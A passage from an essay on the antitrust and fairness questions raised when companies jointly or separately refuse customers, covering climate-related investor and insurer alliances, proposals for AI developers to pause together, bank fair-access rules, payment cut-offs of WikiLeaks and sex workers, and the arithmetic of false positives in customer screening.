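At that stage, the judge had to assume that the states' allegations were true. The investors were also accused of influencing companies they partly owned, which differs from refusing to lend. Still, the ruling should worry banks with similar coal policies. Firms that refuse a customer because they think its business is wrong share a moral motive, and they will often act at about the same time because they are responding to the same news.

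Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. For five years it may not urge companies to cut their carbon emissions, or threaten to sell its shares in them to change their behaviour. The settlement restricts both selling shares and the shareholder pressure that Berk and van Binsbergen prefer. BlackRock and State Street continued to contest the case. Jarvis (2026), in *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed*, reported in November that they had narrowed it, but that claims by Iowa and Nebraska on behalf of electricity consumers would continue.

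Insurers abandoned a joint climate effort even though no court had ruled against it. The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance, founded in 2021, committed its members to reducing the emissions connected with the businesses they insured. Munich Re left in March 2023, citing antitrust risk. In May, 23 state attorneys general wrote to members questioning whether the alliance was legal, and many more left within weeks. The alliance closed in 2024.

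Allianz, AXA, Munich Re and Swiss Re all left the alliance that spring, yet each has ruled out insuring the East African pipeline. Antitrust pressure can therefore end a joint programme without ending its members' individual refusals. But companies that refuse separately lose the assurance that their rivals will refuse too, which was the advantage of a joint agreement in the model of tax havens.

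A single company's rules can achieve some of the same coordination with less legal risk. Visa, for example, fines banks that serve counterfeiters under its contracts with those banks. Courts generally examine such contracts more leniently than agreements between competitors, but AI has no company equivalent to Visa that could set such rules.

### Could AI developers agree on limits?

The debate over joint action by AI developers has mostly concerned slowing down, since a pause is the boldest thing they might agree on. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, examined a proposal under which developers would stop work on a model that failed a test for dangerous capabilities, and rivals would pause similar models. He compared three versions of it:

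- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause. This carries little antitrust risk, but rivals can simply overtake the one that stops.
- Each developer signs a separate contract with an auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, though one company's failed test still halts another company's work.
- The developers sign an agreement with one another. A court might treat this as a plain agreement to restrict output and condemn it without considering its purpose.

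Commitments, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they also prove that the companies have an agreement. Safety concerns may not excuse that agreement. Engineers once defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers because the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly fall on outsiders, but a company's lawyers could still advise against risking years of litigation and triple damages.

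On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to pace its progress, and the heads of rival companies publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, arguing that slower progress would reduce the value of their subscriptions. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, but object to the "shortcut" of collective restraint. The suit may fail because public statements of agreement are much weaker evidence than a signed contract.

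An agreement to refuse certain customers would be less drastic than a pause, since the developers would keep selling to everyone else. But if every leading developer agreed to turn a customer away, that customer could complain of a boycott. The fashion guild's experience suggests that the developers could not fully defend themselves by calling the customer a wrongdoer.

Sharing evidence carries less antitrust risk. In a 2014 statement, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that companies could generally exchange technical information about cyber threats without antitrust trouble. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the statement does not necessarily cover coordination on the pace of development or release timing. A developer stays close to what the statement describes if it tells its rivals how a fraud ring disguises its accounts and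 lets each rival decide what to do.

Companies have little newer guidance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, complained that the two agencies had withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration without replacing them. In February 2026, the agencies asked for comments on new guidelines. A company can ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance, but this often takes months, according to Just Security. The department reviewed medical suppliers' plans faster during COVID-19, according to ProMarket, though its favourable letters did not rule out later enforcement.

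Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for safety discussions. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, replied that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use both to keep out competitors. The Justice Department's antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, thought existing law was flexible enough and offered to meet any developer with a concern. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still discussed whether an exemption was needed.

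The White House has encouraged developers to cooperate. Under an accord of 29 September, signatories agreed to meet regularly and establish safety standards (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). Federal officials would find it awkward to prosecute companies for attending such meetings. But a voluntary accord cannot suspend the Sherman Act, and state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue.

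### Banks under pressure to accept customers

Since 2025 the federal government has also discouraged banks from refusing lawful customers, even when a bank acts alone. Bank examiners used to consider "reputation risk", the danger that a customer's bad publicity would damage the bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, dropped reputation risk from its examinations in March 2025, and the Federal Reserve followed in June.

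In August 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans". The order directed regulators to look for banks that had restricted customers because of their political or religious beliefs, or because the bank disfavoured their lawful business for political reasons. In December the Comptroller's office published preliminary findings on the nine largest national banks. The office accused them of restricting or specially scrutinising lawful industries between 2020 and 2023, including coal, oil, firearms, tobacco and adult entertainment.

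Supporters of these measures argue that banks receive public privileges such as deposit insurance and should not use them to decide which lawful businesses survive. Banks reply that regulators had pushed them to avoid controversial customers, as in Operation Choke Point. Both complaints can be true, because a bank that fears its examiner may drop a customer it would otherwise have kept.

Under the order, banks can still reject a borrower who may not repay or a shop that sells counterfeits. The order mainly protects lawful but contested businesses, such as coal mines, and makes it riskier for an American bank to have a published policy of avoiding them. It does not cover hosting companies or AI developers. The Fair Access to Banking Act, introduced in the Senate in 2025, would also restrict refusals by card networks.

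### WikiLeaks and other contested targets

In late 2010 WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, began releasing American diplomatic cables. Within days Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment companies stopped handling its donations. American officials said the releases endangered people named in them. But no court had ordered the cut-off, and in January 2011 the US Treasury said it lacked the evidence to put WikiLeaks on its sanctions list. In *The Costs of Forcing an Online Haven for Racists Off the Internet*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley and Eidelman (2018) attribute the cut-off to pressure from politicians.

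WikiLeaks claimed that the blockade had cut its revenue by 95%. It reported that donations fell from over €100,000 a month in 2010 to between €6,000 and €7,000 in 2011, and that October it suspended publication to raise money. Donations would probably have fallen somewhat anyway after the heavy publicity of 2010. In 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court ruled that Valitor, Visa's local partner, had broken its contract and ordered it to resume processing the donations. WikiLeaks survived, but the remedy took more than two years.

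Sex workers lose services with much less publicity. In 2018 Cloudflare dropped Switter, a social network where sex workers could find and screen clients. Cloudflare attributed the decision to its attempts to understand FOSTA, a new American law against online sex trafficking. In August 2021 the subscription site OnlyFans announced a ban on pornography because of requests from its banks and payment companies, then reversed the decision within a week. The adult industry's trade association, the Free Speech Coalition, reported in 2023 that nearly two-thirds of the workers it surveyed had lost a bank account or other financial service. People who had lost accounts were probably more likely to respond, so the true share may be lower.

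Civil-liberties groups see such cases as evidence that companies may also refuse to serve causes that are merely unpopular. Stanley and Eidelman note that many people once considered advocacy of racial equality, homosexuality or birth control unacceptable, and ask whether the payment companies of the day would have served its supporters. Internet infrastructure companies also can't target specific content. A forum can delete one post, but a domain registrar can only leave a whole site up or take it down.

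EFF adds that infrastructure companies are badly placed to judge harm, and that each refusal invites governments to demand more. Cloudflare reported more such demands after its earlier interventions. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, admitted that he dropped the neo-Nazi site Daily Stormer in 2017 because "I woke up in a bad mood", and said nobody should have that power. EFF wants providers that cannot answer these questions consistently to focus on running reliable services. It said it would "shed no tears" for Kiwi Farms but worried about the precedent.

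A company and its staff have rights too. A small host that must keep a harassment forum online is helping to harass people, whatever it thinks of the forum. Stanley and Eidelman accept that American companies generally have a constitutional right to choose whom they associate with, subject to civil-rights laws and the duties of common carriers. If providers stay neutral, a site's members may also drive the people they harass offline.

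The ACLU therefore rests much of its case on competition. It worries most about services that are vital for speaking online but offered by few companies, such as internet connections. On this view, one of a thousand web hosts may refuse anyone it likes, while the only internet provider in town should serve everybody. That is a sensible way to protect speech, but it would permit refusals mostly where they accomplish little and discourage them where they could stop a project.

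### Why an accurate screen refuses innocent customers

Many wrongful refusals come from ordinary screening rather than politics. Imagine a payment company with a million merchants, of whom 1,000, or 0.1%, are harmful. Its screening software catches 95% of the harmful merchants and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. It will flag

0.95 × 1,000 = 950 harmful merchants and

0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990 innocent ones.

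If the company drops everyone the software flags, about 91% of the merchants it drops will be innocent. The software correctly clears 99% of innocent merchants, but there are so many of them that the 1% it wrongly flags far outnumber the guilty merchants it catches.

Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm the screen causes and prevents. If losing the account costs an innocent merchant $5,000, the mistakes cost about $50 million in total. The screen is worthwhile only if dropping a harmful merchant prevents more than $52,600 of harm on average. If half of the harmful merchants would carry on with another processor, the screen must prevent about $105,000 of harm for each merchant it actually stops. Screening for dangerous DNA sequences might easily meet that threshold, but screening for offensive comics could not.

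Shared blacklists make it more likely that an innocent merchant can't find any bank. Suppose the million merchants can apply to ten banks, all with screens of the same accuracy. If the banks make their mistakes independently, an innocent merchant will almost certainly find one that accepts him, but if they all rely on one list, a single mistake shuts him out of all ten.

| How the ten banks screen | Harmful merchants refused by all ten | Innocent merchants refused by all ten |
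|---|---|---|
| Independently | about 600 of 1,000 | practically none |
| With one shared list | 950 of 1,000 | 9,990 of 999,000 |

*Merchants with no bank left to try, under the assumptions above.*

Refusal is much more effective when suppliers agree to turn away the same customers, as the theory of blocking predicts, but then an innocent customer can't turn to another supplier. American banks already share records of bounced cheques and unpaid fees through agencies such as ChexSystems. Sitaraman cites reports that one flagged incident can keep a person from opening an account for five years. Critics say the system disproportionately harms Black customers and that mistakes are very hard to correct.

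### Notice, appeal and published criteria

Human review can prevent many of these mistakes cheaply. Suppose the payment company has a reviewer spend an hour on each of the 10,940 flagged merchants, at $50 per merchant, before it drops anyone. If reviewers clear 90% of the innocent merchants and mistakenly clear 5% of the harmful ones, the company drops 999 innocent merchants and about 900 harmful ones. Including about $547,000 for the reviews, the screen pays for itself if each harmful merchant dropped would have done about $6,100 of harm, down from $52,600 without review.

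Reviewers make better decisions if they hear from the customer, who needs to know what he is accused of. Published criteria also let honest businesses adjust in advance. In Sitaraman's history, fair exclusion involved general rules announced beforehand and a chance to contest the decision afterwards. He also asks when a company should take an excluded customer back, perhaps with closer monitoring. A passenger turned away for being drunk could board once he was sober, but it is harder to clear a suspected thief.

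European law already requires some of these safeguards. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, hosting companies must normally give reasons when they restrict a user's content or account over illegal content or a breach of the company's terms. All but the smallest online platforms must also offer an internal appeal. In Britain, banks and payment companies must generally give 90 days' notice and a specific explanation before they close an account, if the contract was made on or after 28 April 2026.

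Advance notice also helps harmful operators. A spam pharmacy with 90 days' warning could open a new account before the old one closed and lose hardly any sales. Britain's rules therefore make exceptions, for example where a bank suspects serious crime. A company can also freeze the dangerous part of a service at once and hear the customer's side before deciding on the rest. An honest business flagged by mistake then faces a few days of disruption instead of losing its account.
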